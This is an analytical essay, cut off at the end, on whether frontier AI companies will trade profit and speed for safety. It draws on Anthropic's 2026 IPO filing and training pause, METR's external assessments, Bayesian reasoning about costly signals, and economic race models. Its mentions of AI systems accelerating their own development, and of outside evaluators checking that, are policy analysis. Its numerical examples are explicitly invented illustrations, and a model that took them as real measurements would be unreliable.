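# Will AI companies put responsibility before capability progress and profit? The evidence and how to test it

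## The question and what would count as evidence

A frontier developer is one of the few companies with the money, chips and staff to train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability in existence. The American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Most of these companies say they will develop AI responsibly, but their mission statements aren't enough to establish whether they would give up profit or speed to do so.

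Money is one reason the question has become pressing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up the capital spending that five companies expected for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. That makes as much as $828 billion. In the third quarter every one of the five except Microsoft had negative free cash flow, which means that its capital spending exceeded the cash from its operations. Anthropic has nearly a trillion dollars of computing commitments still to pay for, by the reckoning of a Register journalist whom Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quoted. (An S-1 is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public.)

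Much of this capital has to come from outside investors, who expect a return. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion in its own offering that November (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects his company to be ready for a listing in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

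The other reason is speed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic and concluded that it was developing its AI around twice as fast as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Faster progress can make a lead more valuable, and so give a company more to lose by waiting. It also weakens the usual penalties for carelessness. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that customers and courts punish a bad product only after it has done harm, which may be too late if one system puts its maker far ahead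 of everyone else.

### Responsibility, capability progress and profit

Responsibility here means giving up money, speed or capability to reduce expected harm to people outside the company. Askell and colleagues used a broader definition, under which a company has developed a system responsibly if most people would find the risk tolerable and the evidence behind the risk estimate good enough. A company can sometimes meet that standard without giving anything up. If it tests a chatbot thoroughly because its banking customers insist, the testing is useful but doesn't show what the company would do if the banks stopped asking. The narrower definition excludes such cases, so a company could be quite safe without ever having shown responsibility.

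Acting responsibly can set a company back in several ways. Testing and research take money and staff. A safety limit can make a product worse, as when a carmaker caps the speed of a self-driving vehicle. A company may turn down a lucrative product, such as a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties, an example given by Askell and colleagues. It may also lose the chance to be first. How much this matters is uncertain, because companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and often do better for it. If that holds in AI, companies lose less by being cautious than many executives assume.

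The phrase "people outside the company" matters because a company's decisions can harm or benefit people who are not party to them, an effect economists call an externality. Askell and colleagues illustrated this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes also endanger pedestrians, who, unlike the driver, have no say in whether the car is bought. AI may put very many people in the pedestrian's position, such as defendants who are wrongly scored by a court's risk-assessment software or victims of a cyberattack planned with a chatbot's help.

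Capability progress is growth in what a company's models can do, and the pace of that growth. Profit is what remains for shareholders after costs, including the profits they expect in later years. The two usually go together, but a company can give up one for the other. For example, a company that runs at a loss to buy more chips gives up present profit for capability and, it hopes, future profit, so its losses are not evidence of responsibility.

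People also tend to confuse three kinds of conduct: stating a priority, acting on it when that requires no sacrifice, and acting on it when that requires one. Statements are common. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), but the motto was not binding and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit".

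A voluntary commitment is a public promise, to a government or to everyone, that carries no legal penalty of its own. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by becoming public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects a majority of the company's directors. These arrangements allow directors to give up some profit for the public purpose, but they don't show that the directors will do so.

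Free action is the largest category and the hardest to interpret. A typical example is a frontier safety policy, in which a company publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Writing the policy takes some staff time and earns some goodwill. Following it becomes expensive later, if a test finds a dangerous capability in a model the company has already promised to customers.

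A costly action is one that a company interested only in profit would be unlikely to take. Such actions are evidence of what economists would call a revealed priority, which is how a company weighs two goals, judged by its choices when it cannot have both in full. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test of Anthropic's promises comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". That seems right, so outsiders may learn rather little from years of good conduct in easy conditions.

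### Three rival hypotheses

**(a) Safety and profit mostly coincide.** On this view, companies are careful mainly because the market rewards it. In the standard economics that Askell and colleagues summarised, customers who can see that a product is dangerous pay less for it or go elsewhere, accidents damage a company's reputation, and lawsuits and new regulation follow. A company that expects to deal with the same customers for decades should therefore want to be safe. Amodei's "race to the top", in which safer practice wins staff or customers so that rivals copy it, is a similar argument. If (a) is true, the more careful developers should gain business and recruits, restraint should seldom cost much for long, and severe conflicts between safety and profit should be rare.

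The difficulty with (a) is its conditions. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a large AI model is, and even its developers have trouble. Harm to third parties does not show up in sales. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so it has reason to give too little weight to the largest accidents.

**(b) Leaders care about safety, but competition and investors limit what they can do.** If one company cuts its safety testing to move faster, its rivals may expect to fall behind and cut theirs too. The companies then end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier products. Askell and colleagues argued that such a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because its rivals might, can happen even when every company would prefer to be more careful. If (b) is true, we should expect companies to give up some speed or profit for safety on their own, but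 only up to a limit, which should be tighter for companies with no lead and little cash. We should also expect them to ask for rules that bind everyone, including themselves.

Amodei's plan fits this hypothesis. Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access to a company's systems and staff as an employee, but he said that limiting the pace of progress needs coordination across the industry and then between governments. Kreps raised the less flattering side of the hypothesis when she asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI would loosen their models' restrictions as they lose customers to more permissive Chinese models.

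Hypothesis (b) may explain too much, because an executive can blame competition for almost any decision. To test it, someone has to specify in advance how large a cost the company will bear, or under what conditions it will stop, and then check whether it does.

**(c) Companies act responsibly only where it pays.** Askell and colleagues assumed this for most of their analysis, as a kind of worst case. They did not think it plausibly described real companies, and they warned that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help make them so. (All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation, so they had some stake in the matter.) If (c) is true, companies should be careful where customers, courts or regulators can see and punish a failure, but careless where the harm falls on outsiders or arrives years later. They should also break their promises the first time keeping them becomes very expensive.

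Hypotheses (a) and (c) could both be true, because (a) concerns how often safety and profit conflict and (c) concerns what a company does when they do. In that case, the public would be reasonably safe until the first serious conflict and then unprotected. Only a company's conduct during a conflict can count as evidence for or against (c).

Askell and colleagues also assumed that motives other than profit will rarely push against responsible development. This looks too optimistic for frontier developers. A leader may sincerely believe that the world is safer if a careful company reaches powerful AI first, and that belief is a reason to hurry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledged that the race to the top works better if the careful company is in the lead, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Idealism could therefore produce the same conduct as greed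 for a long time, so proof that a company's leaders are sincere would not show whether they will slow down.

Most of what companies do for safety fits all three hypotheses. For example, a developer might test a new model before release for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Under (a), it does so because business customers and insurers want a supplier with a clean record. Under (b), its leaders are worried about biological weapons, and the test is cheap enough to keep doing despite competition. Under (c), the company wants to avoid lawsuits and a scandal. Research on making models follow instructions reliably is just as ambiguous, since customers also pay for reliability. Even a leader who calls for regulation may want every company bound by the rules, or may expect the rules to hurt smaller rivals more.

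### A worked example with invented numbers

Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule makes this exact. It starts from the odds between two hypotheses before the evidence arrives and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true:

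new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers that follow are invented and describe no real company. The first hypothesis is that a company will accept real losses for safety. The second is (c), that it acts responsibly only where it benefits from doing so. An observer who has no idea which is true starts by giving each a 50% probability.

Suppose the company publishes a safety policy. A company that will make real sacrifices for responsibility would do this with probability 0.95, and one that won't would do it with probability 0.90, because a policy is easy to publish and looks good. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. The odds that the company will make real sacrifices rise from 1 to 1.06, which raises the probability from 50% to 51%.

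Next the company refuses a request on safety grounds and loses a major customer. The probability of this under the first hypothesis is only 0.30, because even a committed company may rarely face such a choice. Under (c) it is 0.06, because a profit-seeking company might still refuse by misjudgement or for some hidden advantage. The ratio is 5, so the odds rise from about 1.06 to about 5.28, and the probability is 5.28 / 6.28, or about 84%. Although the refusal was unlikely under both hypotheses, it changes the observer's estimate far more than the earlier event, which was nearly certain under both.

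Now suppose the refusal also attracted other customers who admired it. A company that cared only about profit might have refused for that reason, so the second likelihood rises to 0.20. The ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability to about 61%.

| Evidence | Likelihood if the company will pay real costs | Likelihood if it acts only where it pays | Ratio | Probability that it will pay real costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
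| None | – | – | – | 50% |
| Publishes a safety policy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Policy, then a refusal that loses a major customer | 0.30 | 0.06 | 5 | 84% |
| Policy, then a refusal that loses one customer and wins others | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 61% |

The likelihoods in the last two rows are for the refusal alone. Multiplying the ratios assumes that, under each hypothesis, the policy doesn't change the probability of the refusal. Real pieces of evidence are seldom this independent. Ten safety documents from the same communications department, for example, are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The example also leaves out (b), which predicts that a company will refuse when it can bear the loss and give in when it can't, so an observer would want to know how large the lost customer was.

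Something like the last row may have happened in November 2026. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). It also announced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. The second likelihood depends on what the company expected when it decided, so one morning's trading deserves little weight. A gain that nobody foresaw doesn't weaken the delay as evidence, but the delay is weaker evidence if executives expected investors to approve, even if the shares had then fallen.

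### Why the record is hard to read

The same delay shows how hard it is to measure what a company gives up, because outsiders see what happened but not what would have happened otherwise. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair argument if training would otherwise have begun in November. If the chips or the data would not have been ready until January anyway, Anthropic gave up nothing by waiting. Dated internal plans could settle the point, but press statements cannot. Nor can they settle Amodei's broader claim that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission, which may well be true but remains the company's own account.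 No document could settle the still larger question of whether the industry would be more dangerous if Anthropic did not exist.

Selective disclosure is a separate problem because companies decide most of what the public learns about them, and even outside reviewers work under restrictions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers said they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help rival developers move faster. A company could give that reason whether it was worried about a reckless race or protecting its lead. The information withheld from the public can be important. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used private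 data to assess the company's August report, and agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

The invented numbers show how much selective publicity can distort the evidence. Suppose that a company faces ten requests like the one in the example and publicises every refusal but never the times it gives in. Under (c), with a 6% chance of refusing each request, it still has a 46% chance of refusing at least once. A company that will make real sacrifices has a 97% chance. An observer who starts at even odds between the two and learns only that the company has refused at least once should therefore put the probability that it will make real sacrifices at about 68%. A refusal on a single known occasion would have justified 83%.

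Hearing of no refusal is also only weak evidence against a company. If an observer would certainly have heard of a refusal on one known occasion, and hears of none, the probability that the company will make real sacrifices falls from 50% to 43%. If only half of all refusals become public, it falls only to 47%. Anthropic publishes more than most of its rivals, which gives both critics and admirers more material. The thin record of a company such as xAI or DeepSeek is mostly a reason to stay uncertain.

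The small number of companies makes the evidence harder to interpret. A researcher who wants to know whether car recalls affect sales can compare hundreds of recalls, but there are perhaps eight or ten frontier AI developers, and they differ in ownership, wealth, home country and distance from the lead. When one behaves better than another, any of those differences might be the cause. The companies also watch and copy each other, so if ten have similar policies, nine may have copied the first.

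Finally, a company's past decisions may be weak evidence of what it will do next, because its leaders can change, sometimes against the wishes of the people in charge. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said in the same Associated Press story on ABC News that Twitter's directors could not have turned down Musk's very high offer even if they had distrusted him with the platform, because their duty to shareholders required them to sell.

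Finances change even faster. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI's losses have widened and Anthropic has overtaken it on revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the coverage Tsai collected. Giving up a hypothetical $200 million contract would have cost Anthropic a sixth of its revenue in the earlier period and little more than 1% in the later one. By that measure, restraint has become much cheaper. But Anthropic now has public shareholders, and computing bills it can pay only if revenue keeps growing, so its conduct in 2025 is a poor guide to what it would do with the same contract today.

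## What economic models predict

Economists usually start from hypothesis (c), that companies act responsibly only when it is profitable, then work out how careful such companies would be. Their models can show how much caution self-interest alone would produce, which helps in judging whether a company deserves credit for doing more. The models can't reveal what the leaders of Google or Anthropic want.

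### What a company loses in a catastrophe

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of an accident that would do $20 trillion of damage. (These numbers are invented.) The expected harm is $20 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion a year. If it could remove the risk for $5 billion a year, doing so would prevent four times that much expected harm but lose money for the shareholders. Stricter courts wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes that they take everything the company has.

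Liability works much better for smaller accidents. If the damage were $500 billion and courts always made the company pay, the company would bear the full expected cost and would take every precaution worth paying for. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover. The victims in that case were identifiable, and Anthropic could afford to pay.

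Many possible harms from AI lack one or both. In an example from Askell and colleagues, people who lose trust in online information would struggle to prove which company was responsible. Future generations can't sue at all. Lawsuits also deter a company only if it expects courts to keep up with the technology and still be able to enforce their judgments. For very fast or catastrophic developments, Askell and colleagues thought rules that apply before harm occurs, such as industry standards or international oversight, might work better.

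Insurance could in principle fill part of the gap, because insurers who have to pay for disasters have reason to charge careless companies more. However, Anthropic warned in its S-1 that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company has also given some uncapped indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses), but it can't pay out more than it is worth.

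Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus treats these harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so this isn't evidence of indifference, but it leaves out the harm to others, which is the externality.

### A race between two teams

Even selfish owners have some reason to avoid a disaster that would destroy their company, but they may still accept a large risk of one if the alternative is losing to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) showed this with a small model.

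Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much the team minds a rival's success. If e is 0, the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

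Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower can do one of two things:

- **Stay behind.** The leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower then gets 1 − e. Its expected payoff is s × (1 − e).
- **Overtake.** The follower must cut its own safety to just below s − lead. It then wins, with an expected payoff of about s − lead.

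Overtaking pays if s − lead is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > lead / e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses

s = lead / e, or 1 if that is smaller.

With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. If it chose 0.6, the follower would expect a payoff of 0.3 from staying behind and 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake. With a lead of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%. A lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety.

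A close race is therefore dangerous even if both teams fear a disaster. Amodei says a few months separate American frontier companies. That seems like a small lead, though nobody knows how much an extra month would improve safety.

A company can have high enmity (e) without any ill will if it sincerely distrusts its rivals' values, and in this model that distrust makes the race riskier. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level general AI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. If OpenAI and its rivals all kept such a promise, e would be close to zero and the leader could be as careful as it liked.

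Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk over many possible races, with each team's capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
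| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 33% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 42% |

Additional teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams gamble in that situation, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

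More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they don't know how strong any team is, including their own. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut safety, while a team without this information must choose one level of safety for every situation. If this result applied generally, it would weaken the case for transparency. But it depends heavily on the model's assumption that teams choose once and can't respond to each other afterwards.

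### When rivals can cooperate

Real companies revise their plans constantly and watch what their rivals do. Askell and colleagues set out when it is rational for a company to be careful in the hope that a rival will be careful too. Let a be its payoff if both are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only the rival is careful, and d if neither is. If it believes the rival will be careful with probability p, it should be careful when

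p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

With the invented payoffs a = 10, b = 0, c = 7 and d = 4, caution is rational if the company thinks there is at least a 57% chance that its rival will be careful. A fine that lowers c from 7 to 5 reduces the required chance to 44%. Making mutual carelessness worse also reduces it. If d is 2 and the other payoffs keep their original values, 40% is enough. However, if overtaking a careful rival is worth 12, caution is never rational, even for a company that is certain its rival will be careful.

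So cooperation becomes easier if companies trust each other more, gain more from mutual caution, lose less when a rival cheats, gain less from cheating, or fear a reckless race more. A company that visibly keeps a promise that puts it at a disadvantage raises its rivals' estimate of p. This may make them more careful, which in turn leads the company to trust them more. A broken promise can have the opposite effect, with each side becoming less trusting and less careful.

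*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that companies calculate less. It simulates 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe developers work s times as fast (here s is a speed, not a safety level) but risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

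In a short race, where the final prize matters far more than income along the way, developers who are all reckless reach the prize s times sooner but keep it only if they avoid a setback. When the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, they would all be better off if everyone were careful. But a reckless developer takes the whole prize when racing a careful one, and shares it only with another reckless one. This makes recklessness more tempting, so careful behaviour spreads only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s).

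If reckless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, the developers would all be better off being careful, but recklessness spreads anyway. Above 78%, they are careful without regulation because the setback would hurt them so much. Han and colleagues concluded that below 33%, recklessness is better for everyone and regulation could do harm.

"Everyone" here means the racers. The setback falls on the reckless developer, and the results also held when the racers shared it, but the calculation leaves out losses to anyone outside the race. If those losses counted, recklessness would stop being justified at some risk well below 33%. Careful developers tend to prevail in long races, where income along the way matters more than the final prize. At a 60% risk, for example, they dominate the long race, while reckless developers dominate the short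 one. Companies that believe powerful AI is near therefore have more reason to cut corners than companies that expect decades of ordinary business.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allowed two profit-maximising firms to change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the firms' own top speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at rate β. Let h be the danger of an all-out race, expressed as a constant rate of disaster. Then:

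- If h is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- If h is between that value and (1 − g) × α, they may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If h is above (1 − g) × α, racing at every opportunity is no longer an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its plan alone), but pacing is.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. With h at 0.9, both firms prefer a safe pace. But if its rival will never slow down, the leader earns 0.3396 (relative to its initial profit) by slowing down and 0.3448 by continuing to race. The difference is small, but a profit-maximising leader would keep racing.

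If the danger is great enough, two entirely selfish firms will slow down together to protect their future profits, so joint restraint does not prove that companies are responsible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is about companies, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a related case that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A company would give better evidence of responsibility by slowing down when the danger to its own profits is small and the danger to outsiders is large.

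Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to a safe pace partly because cheating would provoke a race. If a firm can use a new AI model internally for months before anyone sees it, it can build a large lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. At intermediate levels of danger, firms keep to the safe pace only if this delay is short. Information is useful in this model because firms can respond to each other's moves, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found it harmful to teams that choose only once. Frontier developers look more like the firms that can respond, so there is a decent case for making their internal capabilities visible.

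### What one company can achieve alone

Gan (2026) tried to measure how much harm racing does in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research during a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three. A lab that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

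Gan compared how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative danger for a lab to accept it, with and without a rule that binds all three labs. With the rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough to make up for the delay in profits. A lab on its own counts only a third of the danger it creates, so it needs a reduction of 0.75 points, and the fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5. A racing lab therefore requires a reduction about 33 times as large as the industry as a whole would.

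| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab adopts the common rule alone | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at its rivals | – | 57% |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In this model, a single lab that almost stops its capability research achieves only 27% of what the common rule would. Its rivals slow down too, but far less. Gan applied the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Even if it made every lab raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs would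 respond by racing harder, and the risk would fall only to about 54%.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend 50% on capability research. Gan then chose the strength of the prize to produce that 50%, so the model is not evidence that labs race this hard. If the risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the prize explains somewhat less than half of the difference on average. The common rule's near-total halt also depends on the labs being patient. They discount future profits by only 3% a year, and investors in AI companies probably want a much higher return.

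### Does competition remove careful companies or reward them?

The economic models assume that companies maximise profit. According to one argument, AI companies will have to do so, whatever their founders wanted. Training the best AI models requires more capital than most companies earn, so developers depend on investors, and on chip suppliers that favour buyers able to commit to very large orders. Both prefer the company that promises the fastest growth. A developer that gives up growth for safety gets less money and fewer chips, and so trains weaker models. Such developers eventually fall behind, leaving only profit maximisers at the frontier.

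Anthropic's IPO filing gives this argument some support. The company warned that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also has computing commitments that few companies could meet without keeping investors satisfied.

But selection of this kind may be weak over a few years. If two companies start with equal computing power, and one doubles it every year while a more careful one multiplies it by 1.9, the careful company still has 77% as much after five years. If it multiplies it by only 1.5, it has 24% as much and probably can't compete. So the argument rules out large and repeated sacrifices much more convincingly than small or occasional ones.

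Companies can also protect themselves from investors for a while. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, and Anthropic says its founders' special class of shares carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A defender of the selection argument could reply that selection doesn't require any company to go bankrupt. Executives who expect investors to leave may cut safety spending in advance, and boards can replace executives who don't.

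In his "race to the top" argument, Amodei starts from the same competition for customers and staff but reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. A researcher might turn down a rival's job offer and say she chose Anthropic for its interpretability work, which studies what happens inside a model, or a bank might tell the rival that it preferred Anthropic's safety testing. The rival can stop losing such recruits and customers by adopting the same practices. Anthropic then loses its advantage, but the industry is safer, and Anthropic has a reason to look for the next improvement.

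Gan's model can't capture this, because its labs gain nothing from their customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) includes sales and lets both an AI provider and the firms that build products on its model invest in safety. In a race to the top, though, a rival copies a practice only if the staff and customers it gains are worth more than the practice costs. That may be true of an interpretability team or a published safety policy, but few customers will pay more for a model that arrives six months late. The race could therefore spread many useful practices without slowing anyone down.

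The other objection is that a company has to be near the front to set an example, and being near the front makes everyone hurry. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and noted that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Rivals who copy Anthropic's safety practices will presumably try to match its speed too. Amodei has conceded the point but believes the influence is worth it.

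Gan's numbers give a rough idea of what that bet involves. The risk of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs and 75% with three. To offset how much it speeds up the race, the third lab would have to inspire practices that remove nearly half of the cumulative danger. This test is harsh because it assumes no other company would have taken the third lab's place. If a less careful company would have, the third lab adds no extra competitor, and even modest improvements in practice would count in its favour. But it's very hard to find out who would have taken Anthropic's place.

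### Which assumptions matter

Most of the pessimistic results hold only if first place is worth much more than second. There is some reason to doubt this, because OpenAI had an early lead in revenue and lost it to Anthropic. Companies might still believe that the next lead will be permanent, especially if they expect AI to speed up its own development, and how hard they race depends on what they believe.

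The value of waiting depends on how quickly safety research advances. In Gan's main case, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, even the common rule would not slow them down, since delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can't influence the speed of safety research, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same simplifying assumption. If researchers can learn much about safety only by studying the most capable models, a pause would help less.

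| Assumption | Results that depend on it | Observation that would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions cost speed | The leader's choice of lead / e; the thresholds of Han and colleagues | Dated internal schedules that show how many days each safety test added to a release |
| First place is worth much more than second | The importance of the prize in Gan's model | How much revenue a company loses, and for how long, after a rival releases a better model |
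| Rivals soon notice when a company speeds up | Safe pacing at intermediate danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model | The time between a model's first internal use and its release, recorded by embedded evaluators |
| Companies agree about the danger | Joint pacing by selfish firms | Separate risk estimates by several companies for the same model |
| Safety research advances during a pause | The benefit of any delay | Whether methods developed on older models still work on the newest ones |
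| Companies count only their own losses | Almost all of the models | Spending on precautions that protect only outsiders and that no customer, court or journalist would notice |

Laboratory experiments can test some of this behaviour directly. Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that a team that is behind will accept more risk than the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players did choose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

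How rivals respond to restraint is harder to test, because even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large enough compared with the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins. Otherwise, they speed up. The prize must be more than 3 times that value with three labs and more than 15 times with five, so restraint is more likely to make rivals speed up when there are more labs. Someone with access to OpenAI's or Google's internal plans could check how the company responded to Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 by comparing the computing power it had scheduled for training before the announcement with what it used afterwards.

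## Laboratory experiments on competition and responsibility

Most economic models of AI development assume that companies consider only their own losses. Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave this way by offering participants money for harming a third party and varying how much they compete with each other. The stakes are small, but researchers see every choice, including the kind a company would not make public.

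### The mouse experiment

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Morals and Markets*, in *Science*. They recruited 787 people in Bonn and offered them money for letting a laboratory mouse die. The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, and Falk and Szech kept the ones participants saved. Before deciding, participants watched a video of mice suffocating in gas.

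Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values after an experiment in which people could let a mouse die for money. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46% took €10 and let the mouse die. Others bargained in pairs, a buyer and a seller, over how to divide €20, and a mouse died if they agreed. Of the 36 sellers, 72% were willing to accept €10 or less in at least one of ten rounds. In a larger market of seven buyers and nine sellers, the figure was 76%, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. The differences between conditions were small when coupons replaced the mice.

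*Markets Tempt* reproduces a passage from the paper reporting that 27% of people deciding alone turned down even €50, and that 22% of traders in the two-person market never traded. A model that assumes everyone is selfish is therefore wrong about a substantial minority.

Luetge and Rusch (2013), in *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets*, objected that the moral effects of real markets depend mostly on the rules around them. In their reply, Falk and Szech suggested three ways a market might weaken scruples. Traders can share the guilt, they learn from other people's trades that the deal is normal, and in a large market they can tell themselves that someone else would trade if they didn't. AI executives use a version of the third argument when they say a less careful company would take their place. The experiment gives the third explanation only mixed support, because sellers in the larger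 market accepted much lower prices but were hardly more likely to trade.

### Did it compare like with like?

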